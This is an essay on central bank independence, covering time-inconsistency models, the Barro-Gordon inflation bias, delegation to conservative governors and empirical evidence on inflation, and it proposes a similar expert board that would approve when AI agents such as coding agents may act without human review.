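# Central bank independence as a model for expert approval of AI autonomy

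## What the legislature decides and what the central bank decides

Under central bank independence, a legislature or government sets the aims of monetary policy, and appointed officials whom politicians cannot easily overrule or dismiss decide how to pursue them. Many rich countries rewrote their laws to adopt this arrangement from the 1990s on, according to the OECD's *Central banks' governance and operations*, a comparison of twelve central banks. The arrangement also has some appeal as a model for deciding how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do without a person checking its work. Elected bodies could set the goal, and a board of experts could approve each extension of the system's freedom. Such a board might make good decisions but lack the authority to make them, so its likely performance and its legitimacy need separate tests.

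### How an interest rate reaches prices

A central bank acts as banker to commercial banks and the government, and tries to keep the value of money stable. *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis* (Lastra, 2025) points out that private firms help create money and run payments, but only the central bank conducts monetary policy. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans.

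When the central bank raises its rate, commercial banks pay more for their own funds and charge more for mortgages and business loans. Households with bigger mortgage payments spend less, and firms put off buying new machinery. Sellers who face weaker demand raise their prices more slowly, and employers who need fewer workers agree to smaller pay rises. Economists call this link between demand and inflation the Phillips curve. The rate that matters to borrowers is the real interest rate, which *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, an article by Bank of England staff (Harrison and Waldron, 2026), defines as the central bank's rate less expected inflation. If people come to expect two percentage points more inflation and the central bank leaves its rate alone, the real rate falls by two points, which raises demand, so the central bank has in effect loosened policy.

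A change in the interest rate is usually estimated to take a year or more to have most of its effect on inflation, partly because fixed-rate mortgages keep the same rate until the fixed term ends and firms revise wages only about once a year. Harrison and Waldron describe how this delay can cause problems after a jump in energy prices, which raises measured inflation almost at once through petrol and heating bills. A rate rise in response may take effect only after energy prices have stopped adding to measured inflation, and then it cuts output needlessly and leaves inflation below target. So a central bank has to act on forecasts. The harm from a rate rise also tends to come before the benefit, which is part of why a government might not trust itself with the decision.

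### Goal independence and instrument independence

The usual terms for dividing up this work, goal independence and instrument independence, come from Debelle and Fischer's 1994 conference paper, *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* A central bank with goal independence chooses what monetary policy should achieve. In the paper's example, it could decide that steady prices matter less than steady output and set policy accordingly. A central bank with instrument independence chooses how to reach its goals, whoever set them. Today that mainly means setting the interest rate.

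A central bank can have instrument independence without goal independence. In the early 1990s, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's contract with the government specified its goal, but the bank chose its own methods. A central bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence, apart from some technical choices about how to reach that rate. The Bank of England also had neither in 1994, when ministers still ran monetary policy and Debelle and Fischer called the Bank "explicitly subservient to the Treasury".

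A little algebra shows that the line between goals and instruments is less clean than the two terms suggest. For a single period, Harrison and Waldron's version of the policymaker's task is to keep this loss as small as possible:

L = (π − π*)² + λ(y − y*)²

Here π is inflation, π* is the inflation target, y is output, y* is the output the economy can sustain, and λ is the weight on steady output relative to steady inflation. In Britain the Treasury sets π*, and a committee at the Bank of England sets the interest rate. Nobody outside the committee sets λ, though the instructions it receives imply that λ is above zero. Harrison and Waldron therefore treat those instructions as an incomplete contract.

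Suppose that after some shock the committee can have inflation of 4% with output at its sustainable level, or inflation of 3% with output 2% below that level. With a target of 2%, the loss is 4 in the first case and 1 + 4λ in the second, where λ is the weight a member puts on output. A member whose λ is 0.5 prefers lower inflation (a loss of 3 against 4), while one whose λ is 1 prefers higher output (4 against 5). They vote differently even though they share a target and a forecast. Debelle and Fischer's example of goal independence was this weighing of output against prices, so by their definition even a central bank that receives its target from the government keeps some goal independence.

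Both kinds of independence are also distinct from security of tenure. The OECD's comparison lists both Switzerland and Turkey as countries where the executive alone can appoint and dismiss the governor, even though the Swiss constitution describes the Swiss National Bank as independent. A government that can appoint and dismiss the governor has little need to give orders about interest rates. Debelle and Fischer also used one index for the rules on appointments and relations with the government, and another for the central bank's control of its lending rate and its freedom from having to finance the government.

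A central bank that had to ask the legislature for money every year could have full legal control of interest rates and still feel pressure to set them as politicians wanted. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, covers its costs largely from interest on the securities it holds and does not depend on an annual appropriation from Congress. "Insulation" here means all the barriers that keep politicians from directing, defunding or dismissing the experts.

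### Who writes the goal and who picks the number

A mandate is the goal that a law gives a public body, along with the powers to pursue it. The four central banks in the table all set their own interest rates, but they differ in who decides the rest.

| Central bank | Who writes the broad goal | Who picks the number | Who sets the rate | Who can change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Congress, by statute | The Federal Open Market Committee: 2% | The same committee | Congress for the words; the committee for the number |
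| European Central Bank | The member states, by treaty | The bank's Governing Council: 2% | The same council | All member states together for the words; the council for the number |
| Bank of England | Parliament, by statute | The Treasury: 2% | The Monetary Policy Committee | Parliament for the words; the Treasury for the number |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Parliament, by statute (1989, replaced in 2021) | The Minister of Finance; before 2019, minister and governor by agreement | A committee since 2019; before that, the governor | Parliament for the words; the minister for the number |

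Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but set no numerical targets. People usually shorten these three goals to a "dual mandate" of employment and prices. The Federal Open Market Committee chose the 2% inflation target. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) presents 2% as the committee's own judgment of the inflation rate most consistent with what Congress asked for. The committee adopted the first such statement only in January 2012. It declines to set a figure for employment because, it says, the maximum attainable level can't be measured directly and changes over time.

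The committee reconsiders its statement every January, and the Federal Reserve also chooses what its larger reviews cover. Its *2025 Review* did not focus on the 2% goal. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that he preferred ranges and that agreeing permanently on 2.0% "is asking for trouble" (Fox Business' *How does Fed chair nominee Kevin Warsh view the central bank's inflation*). As chair, he still referred to "our 2% target" in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). If he persuaded his colleagues to change the figure, they could do so without a vote in Congress.

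Experts describe this position differently. Debelle and Fischer concluded that the Federal Reserve had considerable goal independence because its mandate was vague. Lastra writes that central banks typically have no goal independence, because a statute or treaty defines their objectives. They probably mean different things by "goal". Congress set the goal of "stable prices", but the committee set the numerical inflation target, and it had not yet published one when Debelle and Fischer were writing.

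The European Central Bank also chooses its own inflation target, but its mandate is much harder to change. Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes price stability the bank's primary objective and requires it to support the Union's general economic policies as long as this doesn't compromise price stability. The article gives no figure for inflation, and the bank's Governing Council has set the target at 2% since 2021. Every member state must ratify an amendment to the article, so no single legislature, including the European Parliament, can alter the goal. Calling the goal "legislated" is a stretch, because national governments negotiated it decades ago and no electorate can revise it by voting in a new majority.

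Britain borrowed European wording for the Bank of England's objectives but did not give the Bank the European freedom to set its own inflation target. Gordon Brown, who announced the Bank's independence as Chancellor (finance minister) in 1997, had intended its objectives to be "exactly the same as the Fed", but the text ended up far closer to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025, *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*). The part of the 1998 statute headed *Role of the Bank* (1998) requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The same part removed monetary policy from the Treasury's older power to give the Bank directions. Nine people now set the interest rate, five from the Bank and four outsiders appointed by the Chancellor, according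 to the Bank of England's account of its governance.

The Treasury sets the inflation target. Under section 12 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, it must define price stability at least once every twelve months, publish the definition in a notice, and lay a copy before Parliament, which does not vote on it. The Bank of England explained when the law was new that the details of the target are not in the Act, so ministers can change them by letter. The first target was 2.5% on an index of retail prices that excluded mortgage interest; since 2004 it has been 2% on the consumer price index. The current Chancellor's letter, *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024), confirmed that figure. Such letters also describe the economic policy that the Bank must support, and governments have used them to add energy security and climate change. When a member of the House of Lords asked in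 March 2026 about widening the Bank's remit, the Treasury minister replied that the government had no plans to change it (Livermore (2026), in *Bank of England*), and both treated the decision as the government's.

New Zealand has changed the wording of its central bank's mandate most often. The 1989 Act gave the bank a single goal, price stability, and the minister and the governor then negotiated a target. Debelle and Fischer classified the bank as having no goal independence, although a governor who negotiates a target presumably has some say in it. In 2019 a Labour government gave maximum employment equal status with price stability, and the Minister of Finance began issuing the target to a new rate-setting committee. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021 replaced the 1989 Act and kept that structure. After a change of government in 2023, Parliament removed the employment goal. Salib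 and Ghazaleh describe the dual mandate as a short-lived experiment. Its removal also showed that voters could elect a different government and get a different goal within weeks, which could not happen in the euro area.

The term "legislated goal" is accurate for the broad goals that the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand set in law. But the legislature doesn't vote on the numerical inflation target in any of the four systems. A minister or the central bank itself sets it.

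### The scheme applied to AI systems

In the AI version, an elected body sets a goal or a ceiling on risk. An approval body, which is an expert board with some insulation from politicians, decides whether a given AI system may take an autonomy step. An autonomy step is a decision to let an AI system do a class of actions without the human sign-off they needed before. Proposals for expert boards already exist, and the boards' powers vary widely. The scheme described below is simplified, and its details are invented.

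A company that handles card payments might use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little guidance. The agent drafts and tests each change, and an engineer reads the result before it goes live. If the company wanted to drop the engineer's reading for changes to the wording and layout of its web pages, but keep it for the payment code, that would be an autonomy step. The board would look at evidence about the whole class of changes: how often engineers had stopped a bad one, how fast the company could undo one, and whether the agent could reach the payment code from where it worked. It would not look at individual changes, just as a central bank does not set the rate on a particular mortgage. The board might refuse the request, or agree on condition that engineers keep checking one change in twenty. A later request to include the payment code would be a new step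 and need its own decision.

The elected body's role is more general. It might legislate that unreviewed changes must cause no more serious outages than reviewed ones did. Someone would still have to decide how long an outage must last to count as serious, and how sure the board must be before it approves. If the law sets a ceiling on risk, the board only has to check whether the risk stays below it. If the law sets a goal that also counts benefits, such as quicker repairs to faulty software, someone would have to decide how much weight to give them relative to outages, and that weight would correspond to λ.

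A legislature that followed the British pattern would have a minister publish the figures every year and answer for the ceiling. The board would have instrument independence, so no politician could order it to approve a favoured company's agent, but it could not raise the ceiling because an agent had impressed it. A minister might still get the desired approval by replacing the board's members, or by cutting its budget until it could not afford to test anything. Alternatively, the legislature could require only that AI systems pose no "unacceptable risk", and the board would then choose the ceiling itself and judge each system against it. Congress has left the Federal Reserve in roughly this position on inflation.

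## Why a government would give up control of interest rates

A government that hands control of interest rates to a committee gives up one of the few tools it has for raising employment within a single term of office. The standard explanation for doing so is that people may not believe a government's promise to keep inflation low, even when its intentions and forecasts are good, and their disbelief makes low inflation harder to achieve.

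The argument comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which illustrates it with a flood plain. Suppose it is best that nobody builds there, but levees are worth their cost once there are houses. The government announces that it will build no levees. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers later construct the levees. Patents raise the same difficulty. A government that wants inventions has to promise inventors a monopoly, but once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it.

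This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce is no longer the best to carry out once people have relied on it. It can also affect tax rates, according to the Nobel Prize committee's 2004 background paper on Kydland and Prescott's work. Kydland and Prescott made clear that short-sightedness does not cause the problem, since their policymaker considers the whole future at every step. But by the time a decision comes up, people have already acted on what they expected it to be, and nothing makes the policymaker take into account how that expectation affected them. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem, as would any other rule the government could not drop later.

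### Surprise inflation in a small model

In monetary policy the promise is low inflation, and people rely on it when they set wages and prices in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what employers can charge, so employers hire more people and produce more. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

Barro and Gordon (1983) explained in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* why even a public-spirited government would want surprise inflation. Income tax and unemployment benefits discourage some worthwhile work, so employment settles too low, and surprise inflation can raise it. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of the government's debts. Their companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), put US public debt in 1981 at about $1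 trillion, so one extra percentage point of unexpected inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion.

A stripped-down version of their model fits on one line:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)², with y = π − πᵉ

As before, L is the policymaker's loss, π is inflation and λ is the weight on output. The inflation target is now zero, and y is output's percentage distance from the level the economy can sustain. πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they set wages. The new term, k, is how far above the sustainable level the policymaker would like output to be. The halves only simplify the algebra. The policymaker chooses π after people have formed πᵉ, when it is too late to affect it.

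At that point a little more inflation does harm of π per point and brings a benefit of λ(k − y), so the policymaker keeps inflating until the two are equal. Take λ = 0.5 and k = 4. If people expect no inflation, the first bit of it does almost no harm and brings a benefit of 2 per point, and the policymaker's best choice is 1.33%, which raises output by the same amount. But people can work this out. If they expect 1.33%, the best choice becomes 1.78%, and if they expect 1.78%, it becomes 1.93%. This continues until they expect 2%, when the policymaker no longer has a reason to exceed expectations. In general the stopping point is π = λk. Output is then back at its sustainable level, so the only result is extra inflation, which economists call the inflation bias.

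| Case | Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Output (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero inflation, and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| People believe the promise, and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| People disbelieve the promise, and the government does what they expect | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| People disbelieve the promise, and the government keeps it anyway | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |

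A government that can bind itself has a loss of 4, compared with 6 for one that can't. The last row shows why simply resolving to avoid inflation isn't enough. Employers have already agreed to wages that allow for 2% inflation, so output falls when that inflation doesn't come.

Barro and Gordon meant this to explain actual inflation as well as to argue for rules. The bias grows with λ and k, so anything that makes surprise inflation more valuable should raise inflation. They pointed out that the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when inflation is as expected, had risen significantly in the United States over the previous ten to fifteen years. In their theory, that rise would have pushed inflation up.

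A government that expects to stay in office for a while might keep inflation lower than this. In the companion paper, people who catch the government breaking its promise expect the higher inflation rate for one period and then trust it again. With the numbers above, the government gains 1.33 once by cheating (4 less 2.67) and loses 2 in the next period (6 less 4), so it keeps its word if it values next period's losses at two thirds or more of today's. A minister who faces an election soon may value them at less. In Barro and Gordon's own version, each extra point of surprise inflation is worth as much as the one before. The gain from cheating then equals the whole of the next period's penalty, so a government that discounts the future even slightly cannot keep a promise of zero inflation. The best promise it can keep lies between zero and the rate it would choose with no reputation to lose.

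### Why a person and not a rule

Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, so giving experts discretion instead needs a separate argument. Rogoff (2021) gives a good one in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*. Milton Friedman had wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. He did not foresee the changes in payment systems that later made the demand for money extremely unstable, and a country with his rule in its constitution would have had trouble removing it.

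Suppose output also depends on a shock, e, which is equally likely to be +3 or −3, so that y = π − πᵉ + e. People set wages before they know e, and the policymaker acts once it is known. After a bad shock (e = −3), a government with λ = 0.5 and no commitment lets inflation rise to 3%, and output falls to 2% below the sustainable level. Under a rigid rule of zero inflation, output would have fallen to 3% below that level.

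Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a compromise in which the government appoints a central bank governor who cares more about inflation than society does. People know this about the governor, so they expect less inflation. The drawback is that such a governor does too little to steady employment after large shocks. Rogoff showed that the ideal appointee puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. The table compares a conservative governor whose λ is 0.2 with some alternatives, using society's λ of 0.5 to evaluate them all.

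| Who sets policy | Average inflation (%) | Inflation after a bad shock (%) | Output after a bad shock (%) | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government with no commitment | 2 | 3 | −2 | 7.5 |
| A governor who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6.25 |
| A conservative governor (λ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.3 | −2.5 | 6.01 |
| A governor with society's λ and a penalty for inflation | 0 | 1 | −2 | 5.5 |

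The ranking depends on how big the shocks are. If they were five points instead of three, the governor who cared only about inflation would do slightly worse than the government.

The penalty in the last row comes from *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995), which ties the central banker's reward to realised inflation. In the example, the governor would lose 2 for every point of inflation. The temptation to inflate comes from the constant λk, which is also 2, so the penalty cancels it exactly without changing how the governor responds to shocks. This keeps average inflation low without making employment less steady.

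It would be strange to pay a central banker this way, and nobody has needed to. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh noted that a rule for firing the governor when inflation passes some critical value can have the same effect, and that New Zealand's 1989 reform came close to what his theory recommends. A suitable inflation target can also replace the contract. In this simple model, a governor told to aim for −2% inflation would overshoot by two points on average and deliver zero, exactly as under the penalty. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1995) found in a fuller model that a target removes the bias but leaves inflation too variable, unless the governor is also conservative in Rogoff's sense. He still thought targets were much easier to implement than contracts.

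Walsh pointed out that a simple penalty on inflation works only if the governor weighs output against inflation as society does. Otherwise the contract has to be more complicated. He also extended Rogoff's argument that society gains by appointing a governor more conservative than itself. By the same reasoning, that governor would gain, by her own standards, from handing policy to someone more conservative still. A central banker who may choose her own objective therefore ends up putting no weight on unemployment, however much society cares about it. This is a reason within the theory to give a central bank instrument independence but not goal independence.

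### Whether the government can take it back

Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the motive for inconsistency but "merely relocate it". The government that signs the contract is the same one that wanted surprise inflation. Once people have set their wages for zero inflation, the government in the example would gain 1.33 by waiving the governor's penalty. If people expect it to waive the penalty, they will not set their wages for zero inflation. Rogoff recalls that referees made the same complaint a decade earlier, calling an independent central bank a veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked.

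A milder form of the problem arises when the government cares what the contract costs, which it does not in Walsh's model. *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets* (Chortareas and Miller, 2000) showed that such a government prefers a contract that leaves part of the inflation bias in place.

Walsh's reply was that changing an institution is usually harder than changing a policy. A government can announce a new interest rate in an afternoon, but it may need a supermajority to rewrite the central bank's statute, or at least has to act in public. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) developed this reply in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, describing how political institutions can slow down a renegotiation, shrink the gains from it or prevent it altogether. They gave the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. Its treaty is very hard to change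 because every member state would have to agree to an amendment.

The reply looks sound as far as it goes, because delegation does not have to be irrevocable. In the example, any political cost above 1.33 is enough to stop the government. Publicity not only embarrasses ministers but also weakens the effect of inflation, which raises output only when people don't expect it. A government that must first pass a bill or publish an instruction warns wage-setters of what is coming. A legal power for the government to override the central bank's decision may even be desirable. Walsh cites Susanne Lohmann's 1992 finding that such a power can improve the trade-off between low inflation and steady output.

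But these protections only guard against open changes. A government that cannot rewrite the contract may still choose who carries it out. Ioannidou and colleagues (2024), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, collected biographies, press coverage and expert opinions on central bank governors. They found that appointments had become more politically motivated since the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to keep politicians out. McCallum's objection is therefore still strong where the executive can appoint a friend as governor.

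### Whether central bankers feel the temptation

Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice-chair of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, had a simpler objection. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) he wrote that he had never felt the temptation in the job and did not think his colleagues had either. They aimed only for the employment that the economy could sustain. In the model this means that k is zero, so the inflation bias, λk, is also zero. McCallum's 1995 paper similarly argues that a central bank that has made no binding commitment can still respond to recessions and keep average inflation where it should be, and that economists should not presume that it won't.

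If Blinder is right, Barro and Gordon's theory describes modern central bankers poorly. But that may not weaken the case for delegation, since ministers who face an election may well have a k of 4 even if governors have a k of zero. A governor with society's λ and no wish to push output too high would produce the last row of the second table without any contract, so delegation would work even better than Rogoff thought. However, people would have to believe that the governor had no such wish. If they still expected 2% inflation, the governor would choose 0.67% without a shock, and output would fall 1.33% below its sustainable level until they changed their minds.

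A well-intentioned central bank can also misjudge the economy. If it believes the economy can sustain four per cent more output than it really can, it will behave in the model just like a bank that gives in to temptation, and insulating it from politicians will not correct the mistake.

McCallum himself later defended independence on other grounds. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), he argued that lower interest rates begin to raise output and employment within two or three months but take longer to affect inflation, so an impatient policymaker will tend to keep rates too low. This argument does not require anyone to want output above its sustainable level, and McCallum observed that economists from rival schools agree about the delay. He proposed that Congress choose a price index and give the Federal Reserve the technical task of keeping it roughly constant. His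 argument probably explains better than Barro and Gordon's why politicians are poor judges of interest rates, but it requires central bankers to be more patient than ministers, which a long term of office makes more likely but does not guarantee.

Other critics think the whole approach has skewed the debate. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* argues that the theory rests on an implausible view of monetary policy, and that its preoccupation with inflation has led people to ignore the risks of giving central bankers as much latitude as possible. The criticism is partly fair. Kydland and Prescott worried about discretion in anyone's hands, and independence leaves the governor with a good deal of it. Rogoff's and Walsh's models address the benefits of that discretion, but they assume that society knows what the governor wants.

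Lenders want low inflation because unexpected inflation reduces the real value of what borrowers owe them. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that between 1950 and 1989 both inflation and central bank independence varied across countries with how effectively the financial sector opposed inflation. If so, an independent central bank is largely a sign that low inflation already has powerful supporters, and a country without them may see no lasting benefit from making its central bank independent by law.

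One answer is that the law and the lobby may depend on each other. A statute makes clear who is responsible for inflation and when a minister has interfered, which makes it easier for opponents of inflation to protest. Whether the law has any effect of its own is a statistical question, but Posen's argument also bears on the replies to McCallum. A government suffers politically for rewriting the central bank's contract only if somebody is ready to punish it, and Giordani and Spagnolo's institutions cannot supply anyone to do so.

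### Which tasks to hand over, and why experts would stick to them

Many public decisions involve promises that a government will later want to break, but few people want experts to make all of those decisions. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, offers criteria for choosing which ones to delegate. In their model, a politician wants to win the next election and only has to do well enough to stay in office, while a bureaucrat wants a reputation for ability and gains from every improvement in it. They concluded that the bureaucrat is the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort and it is very uncertain how able the person in charge is. For tasks that redistribute income, the answer was ambiguous and depended on what instructions the bureaucrat could be given, though politicians would prefer to keep those tasks regardless.

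In their wider work, they added two reasons for using a bureaucrat, which were the presence of small, powerful groups with a large stake in the outcome, and time inconsistency. They argued for politicians instead where the public's preferences may change, or where a good policy creates losers whom the government ought to compensate from another budget. Setting interest rates fits a bureaucrat's task fairly well, although it moves income between borrowers and savers. Anyone copying the arrangement in another field, including AI approvals, would have to apply the same criteria there, beginning with whether politicians face a comparable temptation.

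None of this explains why the expert would stick to the mandate. Barro and Gordon compare a policymaker who can't commit with one who can, and assume that the second keeps to the rule. Walsh's penalty would supply a motive, but in practice central bankers don't lose pay when inflation rises. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, draws an answer from Alesina and Tabellini's model of a bureaucrat who wants to protect a reputation. He argues that central bankers want the esteem of the public and of their profession, and earn it by delivering what the legislature asked for. A governor who lets inflation rise to help a government win an election loses standing with the people whose esteem she wants. If she values that standing more than short-term popularity or her next job, she has a motive for keeping inflation down that a minister lacks.

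A governor's wish for esteem can hold her to her mandate only if people can tell whether she has delivered, which is why Tucker insists on an objective that outsiders can monitor. They can check a target of 2% on a published price index more easily than an instruction to act prudently. Her society, or at least her profession, must also be one where people still admire officials for doing their duty. Other central bankers and financial economists may respect toughness on inflation more than a faithful reading of a mandate that also mentions jobs. A governor who wanted their good opinion would then win it by drifting towards the single-minded central banker of Walsh's result.

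## What happened to inflation under independent central banks

If the theory of time inconsistency is right, a country that lets an independent central bank set interest rates should have lower inflation without, on average, losing output. Countries with independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation, but economists have found it much harder to show that independence was the cause. Their best recent evidence comes from cases where politicians interfered with central bankers, regardless of how independent the bank was by law.

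### How economists measure independence

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti built the index that many later studies use or adapt. For *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), they scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on 16 criteria, which cover the governor's appointment and dismissal, who makes monetary policy, the bank's objectives, and the limits on its lending to the government. The lending limits carry half the weight, and the total runs from 0 to 1. A law that names price stability as the only goal scores higher than one that adds employment, so the index measures how strict the mandate is as well as how free the bank is from politicians. Adding an employment goal, as New Zealand did in 2019, therefore lowers a central bank's score even if ministers gain no power over interest rates.

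Governments don't always obey such laws, so the three economists also counted how often each country changed its governor. Argentina had nearly one new governor a year from 1950 to 1989. High turnover suggests that governors who disagree with ministers lose their jobs, but low turnover is weaker evidence of independence, because a governor who does whatever the minister wants can stay for decades. In their data, rich countries with higher legal scores tended to have lower inflation, but the legal score had no such link in developing countries. There, inflation tended to be higher where governors changed more often.

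According to the QoG Institute, which distributes the data, a newer index by Romelli (2022) has 42 criteria and changes whenever a country amends its law. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) uses an updated version and counts 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it, across 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. The average score rose from 0.49 in the 1970s to 0.69 in 2018–23.

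### Comparisons between countries

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers made the best-known early comparison in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They combined two older indices to score the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries from 1 to 4, then compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the top score, compared with 8.5% in Spain and 7.6% in New Zealand, which had the lowest scores. Inflation also varied less where central banks were more independent. Growth and unemployment had no clear relationship with the score, so independence appeared to lower inflation without reducing growth or raising unemployment.

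But Germany differs from Spain in many ways besides its central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared a larger group of countries in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997) and controlled for factors such as openness to trade and the government's need for revenue. They found that those factors mattered a good deal and that central bank independence mattered little.

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found a genuine effect of independence on inflation. They also found significant publication bias, meaning that studies with a clear result were more likely to be published. An earlier version of their paper reported that the link in rich countries depended on the period under study and weakened when researchers considered independence together with how the labour market worked. Pooling studies can correct for publication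 bias, but not for a factor that all the studies left out.

Competent government is a good candidate for the missing factor. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) includes a chart showing that countries with more effective governments had lower inflation between 2000 and 2023. Stracca's *The Great Moderation at 40* (2025) compared 37 advanced economies and found that low and stable inflation was associated with the overall quality of a country's institutions, while central bank independence made no significant difference. A government that collects its taxes has less need to print money, and may also be more likely to leave its central bank alone. Stracca's result doesn't show that independence is useless, because independence varied little among the economies he studied. Many advanced economies share the euro and therefore a central bank, and many others have adopted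 similar central bank laws.

### Before and after a reform

Following the same country over time avoids part of this problem, since a lasting feature such as a capable civil service is present before and after a reform. Athanasopoulos and colleagues did this for 134 countries. They estimated that raising an advanced economy's score from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers annual inflation by 3.7 percentage points in the long run. In their model, the reform lowers inflation by about 1.3 points in the first year. Roughly 65% of any change in inflation carries over into the next year, so the reductions accumulate, and nearly all of the effect appears within ten years. For developing countries, the estimated long-run reduction is about 10 points.

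Very high inflation accounts for much of this result. Leaving out years with inflation above 50% cut the long-run effect for all countries together by more than half. Timing is also a problem, because Romelli had found that reforms tend to follow high inflation. A government desperate to bring inflation down may rewrite the central bank's law and cut its own deficit in the same year, so some of the fall in inflation credited to the law may be due to the deficit cut.

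To deal with this, Athanasopoulos and colleagues used only the part of independence that they could predict from a country's earlier law, its neighbours' laws, and whether it had recently been in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) lending programme. The estimates for developing countries were at least as large as before. But IMF loans usually require smaller deficits, so this method probably doesn't remove the problem.

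Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, found that reforms also made central banks more credible. The gain may be modest. A European Central Bank blog post, summarised in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), put it at 6% ten years after an average reform, where credibility means how close inflation came to its target.

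The benefit also seems to depend on the rest of the political system. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that central bank independence reforms lowered inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on executive power. Politicians under weak limits could ignore the new law, while countries with strong limits had less bad policy to correct.

### Nixon and the Federal Reserve

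Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, measured interference more directly, using US presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. He found more than 800 contacts with Federal Reserve officials, including 160 under Richard Nixon and six under Bill Clinton. Because a president may contact the Fed during a recession only for advice, Drechsel relied on an episode where the motive is well documented. Nixon blamed a weak economy and tight money for his defeat in 1960, and in late 1971 he pressed Arthur Burns, whom he had appointed as chair, to loosen policy before the next election. Burns wrote in his diary that Nixon "will do anything to be reelected". The two men were in contact 34 times in six months.

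Burns's colleagues seem to have thought policy was too loose before the 1972 election. From his appointment until then, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the rate-setting committee were for tighter policy. But over the next year and a half, 12 of the 17 were for easier policy.

Drechsel put the number of contacts into a statistical model along with interest rates, prices, output and the government's finances. He defined a pressure shock as an event that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices at first, and he required it to explain most of the jump in contacts in late 1971. The model estimates that ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and raised the price level by about 4% after several years, with no clear rise in output. Six months of pressure at half Nixon's level would amount to 17 contacts and raise prices by about 7% over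 a decade.

Drechsel assumed that prices rise in the first two quarters, so his finding is that the rise continues after that and lasts. His estimates are imprecise and depend heavily on one episode. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, Handlan pointed to the many other inflationary shocks of the 1970s. To check for this, Drechsel left out the contacts and looked for a general inflationary shock in 1971, and prices then rose only briefly. His main results were also similar when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s. Burns may still have needed little persuading, since the economist Robert Hetzel has argued that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power. US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so the estimated 7% rise is a small part of the total, but it is the effect of only six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's. For the 1970s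 as a whole, Drechsel's model attributes a large share of the swings in inflation to pressure under Nixon, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter.

### Dismissed governors and the case of Turkey

Few governments keep such good records of private conversations, but they replace governors publicly. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. Based on news coverage, they classified 50 of the changes as politically motivated, only five of them in advanced economies. The legal index did not predict where these political changes happened.

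The authors then compared countries after a change of governor with countries that had no recent change, allowing for earlier trends in inflation and growth. Interest rates fell and inflation rose after political changes, though the size of the rise is quite uncertain. Interest rates hardly moved after routine changes. Forecasters did not expect looser government budgets after the political changes, which makes public spending a less likely cause. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when the new governor had unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government. In those cases they rose by about one percentage point over two years.

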